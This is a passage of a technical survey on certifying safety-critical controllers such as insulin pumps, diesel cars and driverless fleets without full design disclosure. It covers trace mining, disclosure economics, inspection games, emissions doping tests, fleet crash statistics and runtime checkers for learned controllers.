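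FaultEx also turned the original code into an abstract syntax tree, a diagram of the program's structure. Each path through the tree leads through a set of conditions to a response, such as flashing the lights. Only one condition in the tree involved speed, but the traces showed two, so FaultEx flagged the speed variable. The mined threshold of 140 was above the true limit of 127, probably because the log contained no braking at speeds between the two.

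In another test, the inventors lengthened the interval between changes of the inner lights at high speed from 250 to 300 milliseconds. FaultEx found four modes instead of three because it treated the slower flashing as a separate response. On a larger version with turn signals, it correctly found five modes.

A certifier who notices that the lights sometimes fail to flash might ask for the whole program. With FaultEx, the certifier could instead ask why the deployed system treats speeds above 140 as if the vehicle were stationary, and the manufacturer could answer with one line of code. After the repair, the certifier could test the answer by braking at 150 and checking whether the lights flash.

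FaultEx needs the original control code, the traces, the names of the input and output variables, and the functions that produce each response. To keep the code private, the manufacturer could run the comparison itself on an automaton supplied by the certifier and return only the variable and condition involved. The certifier could not repeat the comparison, so it would have to check that explanation against new traces.

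FaultEx also compares behaviour with the original code, not with the certifier's documents. If the 670G's program always included retuning, the traces would match the code, so FaultEx would flag nothing. Learned components cause a different problem. If a pump's glucose predictor began to read low, the syntax tree could lead an engineer to the rule "stop insulin if predicted glucose is below the limit", but it would not explain why the prediction was low.

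Bartocci (2021) describes CPSDebug, a tool that traces faults in more detail. It produces a series of snapshots showing where abnormal values first appeared and how they spread through the system. The evaluation covered three classes of faults in two models. The snapshots would help an engineer find the cause but would also show a certifier more of the design, so the tool probably suits the manufacturer's own investigation better. Alkhiyami, Martino and Fey propose a framework for systems that explain mismatches between their expected and observed behaviour. A certifier could use the explanation as a lead but would still need independent evidence, because the explanation comes from the system that misbehaved.

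### What a mined model gives away

The certification game protects the design only if traces reveal less than the documents would. For a simple controller, they may reveal just as much. HyMn recovered the simulated pancreas's entire control law from one trace. More generally, a certifier that can predict every dose in every situation has a rule that turns readings into doses, and anyone with that rule can build a pump that doses the same way. The control law therefore can't stay secret from a certifier that has a complete and accurate model of the controller.

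Some of the design can remain private. Many sets of coefficients produce the same doses, so the mined formula may look nothing like the manufacturer's code. Traces also don't contain the training data, failed designs or the reasons for choosing particular gains. The weights of a learned predictor stay hidden too, although a competitor could train another network to imitate its logged predictions. Rules that adapt over time are harder to copy. Lamrani found the 670G's suspected tuning rule extremely difficult to recover from traces, even with the patent available. But this secrecy weakens the certificate, because the certifier cannot work out the effects of a rule it has not recovered.

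The manufacturer may have less to lose than it seems if the product is already on sale. Lamrani obtained the 670G records through the Mayo Clinic, and the manufacturer had published the tuning method in a patent. A competitor with enough records from users could mine a model without anyone's permission.

The certifier may not need the exact control law anyway. Take the thermostat again, with an unsafe set above 85 degrees. Suppose the manufacturer promises only that the controller will order the heater off whenever the temperature is 82 or above, and that the heater will respond within 0.05 units of time. The temperature cannot then exceed

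100 − 18e^(−0.05) = 82.9,

provided that it starts below 82. The certifier can establish this without knowing that the real guard is 80.

A looser promise keeps more of the design secret but leaves a smaller safety margin in the proof. If the heater may take 0.2 time units to respond, the bound rises to 85.3 and the proof fails. The device would still be safe, because its real guard of 80 would keep the maximum at 83.6, but the manufacturer would have to disclose more to prove it.

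The certifier still has to check that the device meets its specification, either by examining traces or by asking questions about them. Even yes-or-no answers can reveal the design if the certifier is allowed to ask enough questions. Suppose a pump's guard is a whole number of mg/dL between 60 and 180. Questions such as "Is the guard above 120?" can each roughly halve the possibilities, so seven answers are enough to find it. A manufacturer could reasonably insist that every question relate to a particular safety requirement.

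### Custody of the traces and the model

If the manufacturer keeps the traces and itself mines the model, it discloses very little, but it also chooses the data and settings used to check its own product. Lamrani wants the traces to cover different activities, mental states, times of day and environmental conditions so that the model is not biased. A manufacturer whose pump performs badly after exercise could leave out the most active patients.

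A certifier that holds everything can check the work independently, but over time it would collect working copies of competing companies' controllers. It should state in advance that its confidentiality duty covers the models it derives as well as the files it receives. It must also weigh the risk of a leak against the need to compare versions when deciding how long to keep both.

For medical devices, it would be better to divide these tasks. Hospitals could keep the patients' records, and a laboratory could mine the model from a sample that the certifier selects. The certifier would receive the verdict, the estimated error and any unsafe run, which it could try to reproduce on a test bench. The laboratory would keep the model under seal for comparison with later versions. The certifier, not the manufacturer, should appoint the laboratory, to avoid the leniency that critics see in Common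 Criteria. The certifier should also have the right to repeat some of the analysis, since otherwise it would depend on the laboratory as it now depends on the manufacturer.

This would be harder for cars, because the manufacturer often controls the servers that store the detailed logs. The certifier could still choose which vehicles and dates to examine once the manufacturer has stored the records in a form it can't alter.

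### Why a manufacturer would disclose anything

In Skysong's account of the game, both players want an accurate assessment, but a manufacturer with a defective product would prefer a favourable one. *Assurance and Sustainability*, a textbook chapter on security engineering, notes more broadly that vendors and customers want different things at several stages. It adds that regulation does not always help, because intelligence agencies, safety regulators and competition authorities have conflicting aims.

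In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that sellers can have an incentive to reveal even below-average quality. Suppose quality is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. Each seller knows its own quality and can prove it but cannot fake the proof, and buyers pay what they expect the product to be worth. If every seller stays silent, buyers pay the average, 0.5. Sellers with quality above 0.5 then gain by proving it. The average among the remaining sellers falls to 0.25, so those above 0.25 also gain by disclosing. This continues until buyers take silence as a sign of the lowest quality.

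In 1983, Robert Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure, such as the loss of a secret to competitors. Let the cost be 0.1, and let t be the quality below which sellers stay silent. Silent products are worth t/2 on average. A seller at the cutoff earns t − 0.1 if it discloses and t/2 if it does not, and it must be indifferent between the two:

t − 0.1 = t/2, so t = 0.2.

Sellers do not disclose if their quality is below twice the cost of disclosure. At a cost of 0.1, the cutoff is 0.2. If sharing traces costs a manufacturer only 0.02, the cutoff falls to 0.04. At a cost of 0.5 or more, nobody discloses. The best economic justification for the certification game is therefore that, if traces are cheaper to share than code, fewer manufacturers have a reason to withhold information as a trade secret.

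A certifier grants or refuses a certificate, rather than offering a lower price when it expects a worse product. Before sale, a manufacturer that stays silent gets no certificate, so it will disclose as long as access to the market is worth more than the secret. After sale, the certificate usually remains valid until the authority finds a reason to withdraw it, so silence has little consequence and the pressure to disclose mostly disappears. The certifier would need the power to treat missing evidence as bad evidence to restore that pressure, for example by letting a permission lapse unless the manufacturer renews it with new traces.

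The theory also assumes that disclosure cannot mislead, but a manufacturer can mislead the certifier with genuine traces by choosing which ones to share. Suppose a pump misbehaved in three of the past 52 weeks. If the certifier asks for any eight weeks, the manufacturer can leave out the bad ones. If the certifier chooses eight weeks at random, it has about a 40% chance of including at least one bad week. With 20 weeks, the chance rises to 78%.

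A manufacturer may also not know how well its product performs in use. In the same model, suppose there is a 75% chance that it has analysed its logs, and the certifier can't tell whether it has. Manufacturers that know their quality is below one-third then stay silent even if disclosure costs nothing, because the certifier may attribute their silence to ignorance. A duty to collect and analyse performance data, like the one in the EU AI Act, makes ignorance less plausible.

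Verrecchia's result also depends on every seller facing the same disclosure cost. With trade secrets, the best designs may be the most expensive to reveal. Suppose disclosure costs 0.6 for products with quality above 0.8 and nothing for the rest. In one self-consistent outcome, sellers with quality below 0.43 or above 0.8 stay silent. Their average quality is 0.43, so even the best seller would lose by disclosing, because it would earn only 0.4 after the cost. A certifier then cannot tell from silence alone whether a company is protecting an excellent controller or concealing a poor one. In another possible outcome, buyers assume the worst about any silent seller and everyone discloses, but sellers above 0.8 each bear the 0.6 cost.

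These models represent quality as a single number, but a pump can be very good at preventing low glucose and poor at preventing high glucose. Its manufacturer could volunteer only the evidence on low glucose. The pressure to disclose therefore works only if the certifier asks for evidence on each safety requirement separately.

### When the certifier can check only sometimes

A certifier can't mine a new model after every software update from every manufacturer. Mathematicians developed inspection games in the 1960s, for arms-control treaties, to study how often an inspector needs to check when each visit is costly and the other side may cheat.

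Suppose a pump maker can save $1 million by releasing a retrained glucose predictor without the tests in its approved plan, but would lose $20 million if the certifier caught it. If the certifier checks a proportion p of updates at random, the expected penalty is $20 million × p. Skipping the tests stops being profitable when p reaches 5%.

This assumes that every check detects the violation. If a check detects only half of violations, the certifier has to check 10% of updates, and if it detects one in 20, the certifier has to check all of them. This is a serious problem for model mining, which can miss a mode that rarely occurs in the log.

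The certifier also has to decide whether a check is worth its cost. Suppose a perfectly reliable check costs $100,000 and catching a violation prevents $2 million of harm. The check is worthwhile only if at least 5% of manufacturers cheat. If fewer cheat, the certifier saves money by checking less, which makes cheating profitable again. At equilibrium, the certifier checks 5% of updates and 5% of updates violate the plan.

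Doubling the penalty to $40 million halves the rate of checking to 2.5% but leaves the rate of violations at 5%, because the violation rate depends on the certifier's costs and benefits. The certifier can do better by publicly committing to check, say, 6% of updates however few violations it finds. With the original $20 million penalty, no manufacturer would then gain from skipping the tests. The commitment may be hard to keep, since an agency whose checks find nothing will face pressure to cut them.

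Model mining could lower the cost of checking. If a check based on traces costs $20,000 and detects half of violations, the equilibrium rate of violations falls from 5% to 2%. The certifier would have to check 10% of updates, but the average cost per update would fall from $5,000 to $2,000. These figures assume that all violations are equally easy to detect, but a manufacturer that knows which modes rarely appear in the logs could skip the tests for those modes. The certifier would therefore still need to inspect the code or run its own tests on some randomly chosen updates, and the manufacturer should not know in advance which kind of check to expect.

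## Testing the fielded product from outside

A certifier working from logs sees only what occurred in use, and the manufacturer may have chosen which weeks to share. The certifier can avoid both limits with black-box testing, in which it buys or borrows the product, chooses the inputs and measures the outputs itself. It needs no documents, and the manufacturer need not know which unit is under test. That helps because a product can behave differently during an official examination. *Probabilistic genotyping code review and testing* (2022) recounts how Volkswagen sold diesel cars that ran much cleaner under test than on the road.

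How much the certifier can learn depends on how easily it can supply inputs. A car takes its inputs from a driver and releases its exhaust through a pipe, so any laboratory with rollers and a gas analyser can test its emissions. An insulin pump is harder to test because the certifier has to replace the glucose sensor with a device that sends made-up readings, and the pump may accept only its own maker's sensor. The certifier also can't observe some quantities inside the product. For example, a tester could see the MiniMed 670G stop delivering insulin, but not the 30-minute prediction that triggered the stop.

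### Robust cleanness

An official test usually covers one sequence of inputs. *Is your software on dope?* (D'Argenio, Barthe and colleagues, 2017) gives formal definitions for checking whether software also behaves properly on other inputs. It uses the term "software doping" for software that departs from its main purpose to benefit the manufacturer. One of these definitions, robust cleanness, requires inputs close to those of the standard test to give outputs close to the standard outputs. Robust cleanness compares a system with its own behaviour in the standard test, whereas most definitions of conformance compare it with a specification model.

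Let x be the standard input sequence and y the output it produces, and let x′ and y′ be the input and output of an altered test. For a system that always responds to the same inputs in the same way, the condition is:

if dᵢₙ(x(j), x′(j)) ≤ κᵢ at every step j up to k, then dₒᵤₜ(y(k), y′(k)) ≤ κₒ.

The distance dᵢₙ measures how far apart two inputs are, and dₒᵤₜ does the same for outputs. The threshold κᵢ is the most the altered input may differ from the standard one, and κₒ is the most the outputs may then differ. Once the inputs differ by more than κᵢ, the limit on outputs no longer applies, even if the difference later falls back within κᵢ.

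For an insulin pump, the standard test might be two hours of made-up glucose readings, with κᵢ set to 5 mg/dL and κₒ to 0.3 units of insulin per hour. If the pump delivers 1 unit per hour at the end of the standard test, it must deliver between 0.7 and 1.3 units per hour at the end of any test whose readings stay within 5 mg/dL of the standard ones.

The two parties have to agree only on the standard test, the two distances and the two thresholds. Biewer, D'Argenio and Hermanns (2019), in *Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems*, call this agreement a contract. The certifier measures the standard outputs itself, so the manufacturer does not have to disclose its control law or parameters. Biewer and colleagues suggest that manufacturers could publish the thresholds for each car model so that buyers could compare them, or that authorities could set them by law.

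Some contracts are impossible to satisfy. Suppose a pump delivers 1 unit per hour in a standard test with a steady glucose reading of 118 mg/dL, and 3 units per hour in another with a steady reading of 122. If κᵢ is 2 and κₒ is 0.5, a reading of 120 is within κᵢ of both. The pump would have to deliver at most 1.5 units per hour to match the first test and at least 2.5 to match the second. This can easily happen near a guard, where a small change in the reading is supposed to cause a large change in the dose. The parties would have to keep the standard inputs away from guards or accept a large κₒ there.

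*Conformance Relations and Hyperproperties for Doping Detection in Time and Space* (2020) adds a tolerance in time, which helps when a system makes the right switch slightly early or late, but not when the standard reading stays just above the guard and the altered one just below. Another variant, func-cleanness, replaces the two thresholds with a function, so that the permitted difference in output grows with the difference in input. This suits a controller that responds gradually, but a jump in output at a guard can still exceed the permitted difference.

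Real products vary a little from run to run, so the full definition has two parts. Every output of the altered test must be close to some output that the standard test can produce, and every output that the standard test can produce must be close to some possible output of the altered test. Testing cannot confirm the second part, because a tester who has not seen an output cannot conclude that the system cannot produce it. Biewer and colleagues prove that a clean system passes every test their algorithm generates. A failure therefore shows a breach of the contract, provided the measurements are right, but passing any number of tests does not prove that a system is clean.

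### Tests on diesel cars

Biewer and colleagues tried the method on a Nissan NV200 Evalia with a 1.5-litre Renault diesel engine. The standard test was the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), a speed profile of about 20 minutes that had served for the car's type approval. The input was the car's speed, and the output was the average mass of nitrogen oxides (NOx) it emitted per kilometre. The researchers set κᵢ at 15 km/h and κₒ at 180 mg/km. A human driver then followed the NEDC and two altered versions on rollers:

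| Cycle | Change from the NEDC | NOx (mg/km) | Difference from the NEDC | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEDC | None | 180 | | Reference |
| PowerNEDC | Acceleration raised from 0.94 to 1.5 m/s² at four points | 204 | 24 | Pass |
| SineNEDC | Speed swings up and down by as much as 5 km/h, about every 13 seconds | 584 | 404 | Fail |

Both altered drives stayed within 15 km/h of the NEDC as driven. The SineNEDC more than tripled the emissions, and the difference was more than twice what the contract allowed. The car emitted slightly less carbon dioxide on the SineNEDC than on the NEDC (182 grams per kilometre, against 189), so burning more fuel does not explain the increase.

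One reason for caution is that the NEDC result did not match the car's data sheet, which Biewer and colleagues attribute to a lack of calibration and of the manufacturer's usual optimisations. However, a standard output that is too high makes the test more lenient. If the car had emitted 80 mg/km on the NEDC, the legal limit in the laboratory, the contract would have allowed 260 mg/km on the other cycles, and the result of 584 mg/km would still have failed. A more serious weakness is that the published results give one figure per cycle, so they do not show how much the emissions would vary if the same driver repeated the same cycle.

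The failure also does not show intent. The car cleans its exhaust partly by feeding some of it back into the engine through a software-controlled valve, and constant changes of speed may disrupt that process for innocent reasons. This result would give a certifier grounds to ask the manufacturer how the software controls the valve.

Choosing good altered cycles by hand is slow, and testing each one takes 20 minutes in the laboratory. In *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight*, Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023) used a computer to search for them. They recorded ordinary road drives in two Audi A6 diesels, from 2020 and 2021, through the cars' diagnostic ports. From these records they built a simple model that predicts emissions at a given speed and acceleration by averaging all the values recorded within 2 km/h and 2 m/s² of them. A search algorithm then tried up to 3,000 variations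 of the NEDC on the model to find the one whose predicted emissions differed most from those of the standard cycle.

| | 2020 Audi A6 | 2021 Audi A6 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted NOx on the NEDC (mg/km) | 86 | 9 |
| κₒ (mg/km) | 88 | 40 |
| Highest output the contract allows (mg/km) | 174 | 49 |
| Highest predicted output found (mg/km) | 182 | 11 |
| Result | Predicted to fail | No violation found |

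For the 2021 car, even 100 runs of the search found nothing worse than 11 mg/km. (The paper prints a limit of 172 for the older car, from a baseline of 84, but its own estimate of 86 gives 174.)

All of these emissions are predictions, because the researchers left driving the cycles on rollers to future work. The 2020 car's result therefore justifies further testing but is not yet conclusive. The margin is only 8 mg/km, and the model is crude. It averages over 2 m/s², while PowerNEDC differs from the NEDC by at most 0.56 m/s², so the model would distinguish the two cycles poorly. It also doesn't account for what the car was doing a minute earlier, which affects the temperature of the exhaust system.

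The procedure is still a good use for a mined model, because if the car emits too much on the suggested cycle, the measurement is valid evidence however poor the model was. If it doesn't, the tester adds the new data to the model and searches again. A certifier could likewise search an automaton mined from a pump's log for a run that reaches dangerously low glucose, then feed the readings from that run to a real pump on a bench.

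### Emissions checks in the EU

Outside testing is already a routine part of enforcing car emissions rules in the EU. Regulation (EU) 2018/858 requires each member state to test vehicles on the market, with at least one test for every 40,000 new vehicles registered there in the previous year and never fewer than five. An authority that carries out more than five tests must devote at least a fifth of the required minimum to emissions. A country with two million new registrations must therefore run at least 50 tests, including at least 10 for emissions. EU rules also let accredited independent laboratories test cars that customers are driving.

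Some of these tests take place on public roads. A valid drive lasts 90 to 120 minutes and covers roughly equal distances at urban, rural and motorway speeds. The rules exclude very gentle and very aggressive driving, but the tester chooses the route and traffic varies, so no two drives are the same. The NOx limit is higher than in the laboratory, at 168 mg/km for the 2020 Audi and 120 mg/km for its successor.

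Private owners can run an approximate version of the road test with LolaDrives, a free phone app that reads the car's diagnostic port. Biewer and colleagues used it for their Audi recordings. Only two of the six drives met all the conditions for a valid test. In those two, the 2020 car emitted 215 mg/km and exceeded its limit, while the 2021 car emitted 30 mg/km and passed easily. An adapter fault, too little acceleration in town and too large a difference in altitude invalidated the other four. The 2020 car emitted only 100 mg/km on its invalid drive, which had too little acceleration, so a tester who drove gently would have seen no problem.

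The app takes its NOx readings from the car's own sensors. A tester who doubts the manufacturer's software has reason to doubt those readings too. An official test avoids this problem by attaching separate equipment to the exhaust pipe.

Regulators sometimes combine outside testing with access to design information. The German Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) tests cars on rollers and in traffic, and manufacturers also give it the documentation and specifications of their engine software, according to its *Investigation of Engine Control Software*. Its analysts search these documents for functions that reduce emission control, and the authority then uses further emissions tests to help decide whether a function is permissible. The law may allow such a function, for example to protect the engine, so a measurement alone may not be enough to decide.

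Third parties without such documents need a systematic way to test. *VW defeat devices*, by the research organisation International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), describes a seven-step method that governments and outsiders can use to detect an inappropriate change in a car's emission control. It illustrates the method on two Mercedes-Benz C-Class cars.

Emissions are relatively easy to test from outside because the law sets one limit for each pollutant, anyone can drive the car, and an analyser gives the result the same day. A driverless car has no single output that can be checked this way. Still, a certifier could use the same arrangement for other products by requiring a minimum number of tests each year, testing units that the manufacturer has not selected, and giving independent laboratories the right to take part.

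### Counting failures across a fleet

A laboratory can test a few products for a few hours. A fleet in daily use meets conditions that no tester would think of, and its record can put a limit on how often failures occur. Suppose that each of n independent trials has a probability p of failure, and none of them fails. The probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that probability falls to 5%:

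(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

Take fatal crashes as an example. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the rate for human drivers in the United States at 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet's rate is below 1.1, its operator would need

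3 ÷ (1.1 / 100,000,000) ≈ 273 million miles

without a fatal crash. The largest American operator, Waymo, had reported 170.7 million miles with no human at the wheel by the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Even if none of those miles had included a fatal crash, the upper bound would have been about 1.8 per 100 million, which is above the human rate. A single fatal crash raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n and the required distance to about 430 million miles.

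The 3/n bound assumes independent trials, and field data may not meet that assumption. In the 670G trial, 60 patients used their pumps for three months, or about 5,400 patient-days. If no pump had failed, 3/n would give an upper bound of one failure in 1,800 patient-days. But one patient's days resemble each other, and a certifier who counted each patient as one trial could conclude only that fewer than about 5% of patients would see a failure in three months. Cars that run the same software are not independent either, because one fault can affect all of them on the same day.

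Less severe crashes are common enough to compare directly. Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, compared its crashes over 7.1 million driverless miles with human benchmarks. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that they found Waymo's rate was 80% lower for crashes with a reported injury and 55% lower for crashes reported to the police. Their 2025 study extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and split the crashes into eleven types. Waymo's rate was furthest below the human benchmark for collisions between vehicles at intersections, and it was also significantly lower for injury crashes involving a single vehicle.

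*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* reports insurance data that support the same conclusion. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general. Compared with human drivers of the newest cars, which have modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

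Waymo supplied much of this evidence. The crash studies use its mileage figures and the crash reports it must file with the US road-safety regulator. Police and insurers can check many of the crashes. Outsiders cannot easily check the mileage, but small errors in it would matter little. If the true mileage were 10% lower than stated, the 80% reduction would become 78%, and Waymo would have to overstate its mileage fivefold to create the whole effect. The choice of comparison group is a bigger source of doubt, because driverless cars and human drivers do not cover the same roads in the same weather.

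*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types without using mileage. Suppose 40 of every 100 human crashes happen at intersections, but 20 of every 100 driverless ones do. Relative to human drivers, the driverless cars then do better at intersections than elsewhere. This method works for every company that files crash reports, but it cannot show whether a fleet is safer overall, because a fleet with ten times as many crashes of every type would have the same mix.

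Fleet statistics don't test conformance directly either. A fleet might crash far less often than human drivers while operating on roads its specification excludes, or crash often while meeting every requirement of a weak specification. These figures are most useful to a certifier when the specification itself includes a rate, such as a maximum number of injury crashes per million miles.

### Rare conditions and old data

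Robust cleanness covers only inputs near the standard test, and a fleet's record covers only situations the fleet has encountered. Both would have missed the 737 MAX's MCAS function, since it rarely activated in normal flight. Outside testers' one good option is to create the rare condition on purpose. A certifier with the real flight computer on a test rig could feed it one false angle-of-attack reading and watch MCAS respond within minutes. But someone has to think of that fault, and the number of possible combinations of faults grows quickly.

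Updates cause a different problem, because every new version starts with no record of its own. Waymo's total rose from 170.7 million miles at the end of December 2025 to 200 million in February 2026, or roughly 15 million miles a month. If Waymo replaced the driving software every month, each version would drive only about that far. Even with no fatal crashes, the upper bound on its fatal crash rate would be 20 per 100 million miles, at least 14 times the human rate. Crash studies can also lag behind updates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* appeared in October 2026, but its driverless crashes date from 2021 to 2024.

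A manufacturer could fairly object that miles driven on earlier versions should count for something, since most of the program survives an update. How much they should count depends on what changed, which an outside tester cannot see. The tester can, however, repeat a fixed set of tests on each version and compare its outputs with the previous version's. A laboratory could run the three Nissan cycles in about an hour of driving. A large difference would show that the old record no longer applies, while a small one would support relying on it, at least for conditions like those tested.

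### Who sets the thresholds

The verdicts also depend on the choice of thresholds. The 2020 Audi's worst predicted cycle was 96 mg/km above its standard output, so it failed with κₒ set to 88 but would have passed with the Nissan's 180. The Audi thresholds are more clearly justified because they equal the gap between the legal limits on the road and in the laboratory.

A threshold set relative to the car's own test result can be stricter or looser than the law. The 2021 Audi did so well on the standard test that 50 mg/km would count as a violation, although the law allows it 120 on the road. The 2020 car could emit 174 mg/km without breaching its contract, which is above its legal limit of 168. A car that ran much cleaner outside the test could also fail, because the contract limits the difference between outputs in both directions. That makes sense for an insulin pump, since too little insulin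 is also dangerous, but not for exhaust. A certifier should therefore apply the legal limit alongside the contract.

Biewer and colleagues reply that a contract with very generous thresholds can still produce convincing evidence. The Nissan result supports this claim, since the car would have failed on the SineNEDC even with κₒ at 400. However, generous thresholds catch only gross violations, and a manufacturer that knows the thresholds can design its product to stay just within them.

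Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose that an authority first make an explicit value judgement, setting the acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs to which it applies. A statistical method then estimates whether the system meets that figure, without access to its internals. The method makes many small random changes to an input, records how confident the network is in its most likely wrong answer, and estimates from the spread of those scores how often the network would choose a wrong answer. Someone who buys a finished car would struggle to apply this method, because they can see whether the car brakes but seldom how confident the network is. The estimate also assumes that the scores follow a normal distribution, if necessary after a transformation, and Levy and Perl acknowledge that this does not always hold.

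Publishing the acceptable probability of failure would at least let outsiders work out whether they can check it by testing. Levy and Perl report that aviation allows at most one failure in a billion hours for critical functions such as flight control. By the 3/n rule, a certifier would need three billion hours without a failure to check that rate. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying ten hours a day on unchanged software, would take about 82 years to accumulate those hours.

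## Certifying a small checker instead of the learned controller

A certifier cannot wait 82 years for a fleet to demonstrate its safety, and the manufacturer may never let it see a learned controller's weights. The manufacturer can avoid both problems by keeping the learned controller secret and adding a run-time checker, a small program that tests each action before the machine carries it out and can substitute a safer one. If the checker and the substitute are sound, the system stays out of the unsafe set whatever the learned controller does, so the certifier needs to examine only those two parts.

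Engineers call the parts of a system on which safety depends the trusted base. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Control*, show why it should be small. Proving the seL4 operating-system kernel correct, for example, took about 200,000 lines of proof and 25 to 30 person-years, though the kernel has only about 10,000 lines of code. *Certified Control* aims to reduce verification effort, not to protect trade secrets, but code that nobody has to verify can also stay confidential. The manufacturer can retrain the controller without affecting the safety argument, as long as the checker still works the same way.

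### A backup controller and a switching rule

The Simplex architecture pairs an unverified controller with a simpler, verified backup. Similarly, the Boeing 777 has a secondary controller that uses control laws from the older 747 to keep the aircraft within the 747's limits.

The switching rule depends on a recoverable region R, the set of states from which the backup can keep the system safe indefinitely. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define it as the largest set that contains no unsafe state and satisfies

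if s is in R, then f(s, β(s)) is in R,

where s is the current state, β(s) is the backup's action and f gives the next state. If the learned controller proposes action a, the checker calculates f(s, a) and switches to the backup if the result lies outside R. A system that starts in R therefore never leaves it, because the checker accepts only actions that stay inside and the backup stays inside by definition.

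Phan and colleagues tried this on a simulated rover that steers between obstacles. Its top speed v is 0.8 m/s and its maximum braking a is 1.6 m/s², so its braking distance, v²/(2a), is at most 0.2 m. They added a safety distance of 0.2 m, plus 0.01 m for obstacles that stick out between the sensors' lines of sight. At top speed, the rover must therefore stay at least 0.41 m from the nearest obstacle. The checker simulates each proposed action for a tenth of a second and brakes if the result would break this distance rule. The learned controller regains control once the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away, which prevents rapid switching between the two.

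*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a cruder rule that needs no simulation. The checker shrinks R by the greatest distance the state can move in one time step and switches as soon as the system leaves the smaller region. At top speed, the rover would brake about 8 cm sooner.

A certifier could check the rover's rule without knowing how the neural network steers. The backup took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, and the network retrained itself while the backup was in control. After about 71,000 updates, the network broke the rule in 8 of 1,000 test runs, down from 100. A certificate for the network would have been out of date after the first update, but the rule did not change.

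Simplex still requires the manufacturer to open the backup controller for verification in advance. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues replace this verification with further runtime checks that use no internal information about either controller. They prove that the design is safe and report that it prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks, even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

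### A limit on the probability of failure

The basic switching rule assumes that the checker can predict the next state exactly, but wind, traffic and worn parts make real motion partly random. Zhong, Lavaei and colleagues (2021), in *Safe-visor Architecture for Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, therefore limit the probability of failure instead. The designer chooses a number of time steps H and a maximum acceptable probability η, and the construction guarantees that

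P(the system violates its specification within H steps) ≤ η.

The backup, called the safety advisor, is a table computed in advance from a simplified model that divides the possible states into cells. For each cell, the table gives the action most likely to meet the specification. A supervisor runs two tests on each action from the learned controller. It rejects the action if the simplified model would no longer track the real system closely enough. Otherwise, it estimates the probability of violating the specification over the whole period, assuming the advisor takes over from the next step, and accepts the action only if the estimate is at most η.

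The more risk the earlier steps carried, the less the supervisor allows in later ones. For one class of specification, and leaving out a correction for the model's inaccuracy, the estimated risk is 1 minus the product of two probabilities: that the steps so far were safe, and that the rest of the period will be. Suppose η is 0.1 and the first probability is 0.96. If the proposed action makes the second probability 0.95, the estimated risk is 1 − 0.96 × 0.95 = 0.088, and the supervisor accepts the action. If the second probability is 0.93, the estimated risk is 0.107, and the supervisor rejects the action. It might have accepted the same action if the earlier steps had been less risky.

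Zhong and colleagues simulated a small electric motor 100,000 times, with limits on its speed and current over seven minutes and η set to 0.001. Every run violated the specification when the learned controller acted alone, but none did with the supervisor, which accepted 84.73% of the learned controller's actions. In a test with two cars, a controller that chose its inputs at random met the specification in 55.87% of runs. Adding the supervisor raised this above the required 90%, but it accepted only 27.27% of the inputs.

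The time limit matters when a certifier interprets η. If a motor's chance of a violation were right at the limit of 0.001 in each seven-minute period, its chance of at least one violation in a day would be about 19%. The simulated motor did far better than the limit, but the proof guarantees only the limit.

Memory use is another obstacle. The two-car example has three variables, yet a table with a million cells would have needed about 149,000 gigabytes of memory. Zhong and colleagues reduced the model to one variable, which needed less than two megabytes. Later versions handle deliberate disturbances as well as noise. *Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Games* (2022) applies one to a physical test bed, and *Towards Safe AI* (Zhong, Cao and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates one on a quadrotor.

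### Making the controller supply the evidence

The rover's checker reads distances directly from sensors. A car usually finds obstacles with large neural networks, and a checker that relied on their output would bring them back into the trusted base. Jackson and colleagues argue that giving the checker its own, simpler way of detecting obstacles fails too. Their example is LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses, in falling snow. If the checker brakes when 10% of the pulses come back from nearby, snowflakes will stop the car on an empty road, and the checker could still miss a motorcycle that blocks fewer than 10%. Raising the threshold to 90% would make it miss far more. Telling snowflakes from obstacles takes complex software, which is hard to verify.

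Certified control gives that work to the secret controller and makes it justify the result:

1. The controller chooses an action, such as driving on at the same speed, and selects LiDAR readings that show the lane is clear. It leaves out readings that it attributes to snow.
2. It sends the checker the action and the selected readings, along with any interpretation the checker needs. Jackson and colleagues call this bundle a certificate, but it is unrelated to the certifier's. The sensor signs its readings cryptographically, so the controller can select readings but cannot invent them.
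3. The checker tests whether every reading comes from beyond the car's stopping distance, whether the readings span the whole lane, and whether the gaps between them are small enough.
4. If the bundle passes, the action goes ahead. If not, the checker blocks the action or replaces it with a safer one.

Each distant reading shows that the laser had a clear path to that point. If the readings cover the lane without large gaps, no obstacle both wider and taller than the gaps can be within the stopping distance. The controller may use any method to recognise snow. If it wrongly discards readings from a real obstacle, it leaves a gap, and the checker rejects the bundle. The signature would also have to cover the time of each reading, because otherwise a faulty controller could reuse a scan of an empty road.

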